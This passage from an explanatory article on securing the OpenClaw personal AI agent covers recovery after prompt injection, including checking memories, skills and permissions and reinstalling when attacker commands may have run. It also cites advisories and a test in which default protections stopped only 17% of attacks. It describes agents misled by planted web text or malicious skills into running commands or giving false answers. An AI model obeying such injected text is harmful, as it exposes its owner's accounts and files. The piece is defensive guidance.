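4. Inspect the memory files, operating rules, heartbeat checklist, scheduled jobs, skills, approved senders, paired devices and command permissions. The operating system has its own scheduled tasks and startup programs, which also need checking.
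5. Rebuild the system if an attacker's command may have run outside a sandbox. This means reinstalling the operating system and OpenClaw, restoring documents from before the attack, and copying back only those memories and settings the owner has read.

*Agent Incident Runbook*, a practitioner's guide, warns against replacing keys or restoring files before saving the evidence, because people sometimes delete the only transcript that explains what happened. But if a thief is emptying an account, the owner should block access at once. Doing so from another device leaves the evidence on the laptop untouched.

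If an injection only made the model give a false answer, or if the software refused the command, deleting the poisoned text and correcting the settings may be enough, without reinstalling. But an attacker who ran commands on the host could also have edited the logs. When the owner can't establish what ran, reinstalling is usually safer than searching for every change, although it can take a day and may lose recent work.

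Before reconnecting, the owner should replace the gateway token and fix the original cause. Adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions is a poor repair if the assistant still has the permission that the attacker used.

### Who should run such an assistant

In May, OpenClaw's developers called the software "both a product and an experiment" and acknowledged that no setup was perfectly secure. They also warned against using older, smaller or weaker models for assistants that have tools or read untrusted inboxes.

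That warning affects owners who run a model at home to keep their data there. In October, the audit warned about models with up to 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) if they had web tools and no sandbox. Even at half a byte per parameter, a 300-billion-parameter model needs about 150 GB of memory, far more than most laptops have. Owners who still want a local model on an ordinary laptop should therefore give up web tools or use a sandbox.

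In November, OpenClaw told owners they were "in good shape" if they stayed with its defaults. That is fair about strangers' access to an ordinary installation, but too reassuring about an assistant that reads web pages and runs unsandboxed commands without approval.

Zheng and colleagues wrote their June guide for people without technical training and do not advise them against using these assistants. Their seven precautions are a limited system account, careful choice of plugins, a sandbox, backups with confirmation of risky actions, protected keys, prepaid model use and cautious updates. They also offer a skill that applies some of the settings. Prepayment is especially practical because the service stops when the money runs out. But they leave testing how well their advice works in practice to future research, and their plugin advice relies heavily on ClawHub and an automatic checker,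 both of which can miss malicious skills. They also cite a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped only 17% of attacks on average across 47 scenarios.

China restricted the use of OpenClaw in March 2026, and Zheng and colleagues cite a separate alert about serious security risks from CNCERT/CC, the country's computer emergency response centre. They also report that agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance that treats autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors. Its title, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, suggests conditions on use rather than a general ban. An employee whose organization forbids such software should also keep work mail and files out of a personal assistant at home.

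People who can't answer the five questions, or who couldn't recover their computer from a backup, should not give an assistant shell access to it. Neither should anyone whose computer holds other people's confidential records, because those people have not agreed to the risk. Both groups can still use an assistant that can't run commands or access private accounts, which needs much less supervision.

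Many valuable tasks don't require giving an assistant broad access. Zheng and colleagues mention personal news briefings drawn from more than 100 sources, searchable collections of web pages, and task lists made from meeting recordings. An assistant can prepare the briefing without reading private mail or running commands on the owner's main computer, and if a planted article deceives it, the likely result is a bad briefing. An owner who needs the assistant to have shell access can start on a separate machine that holds only copies of files.
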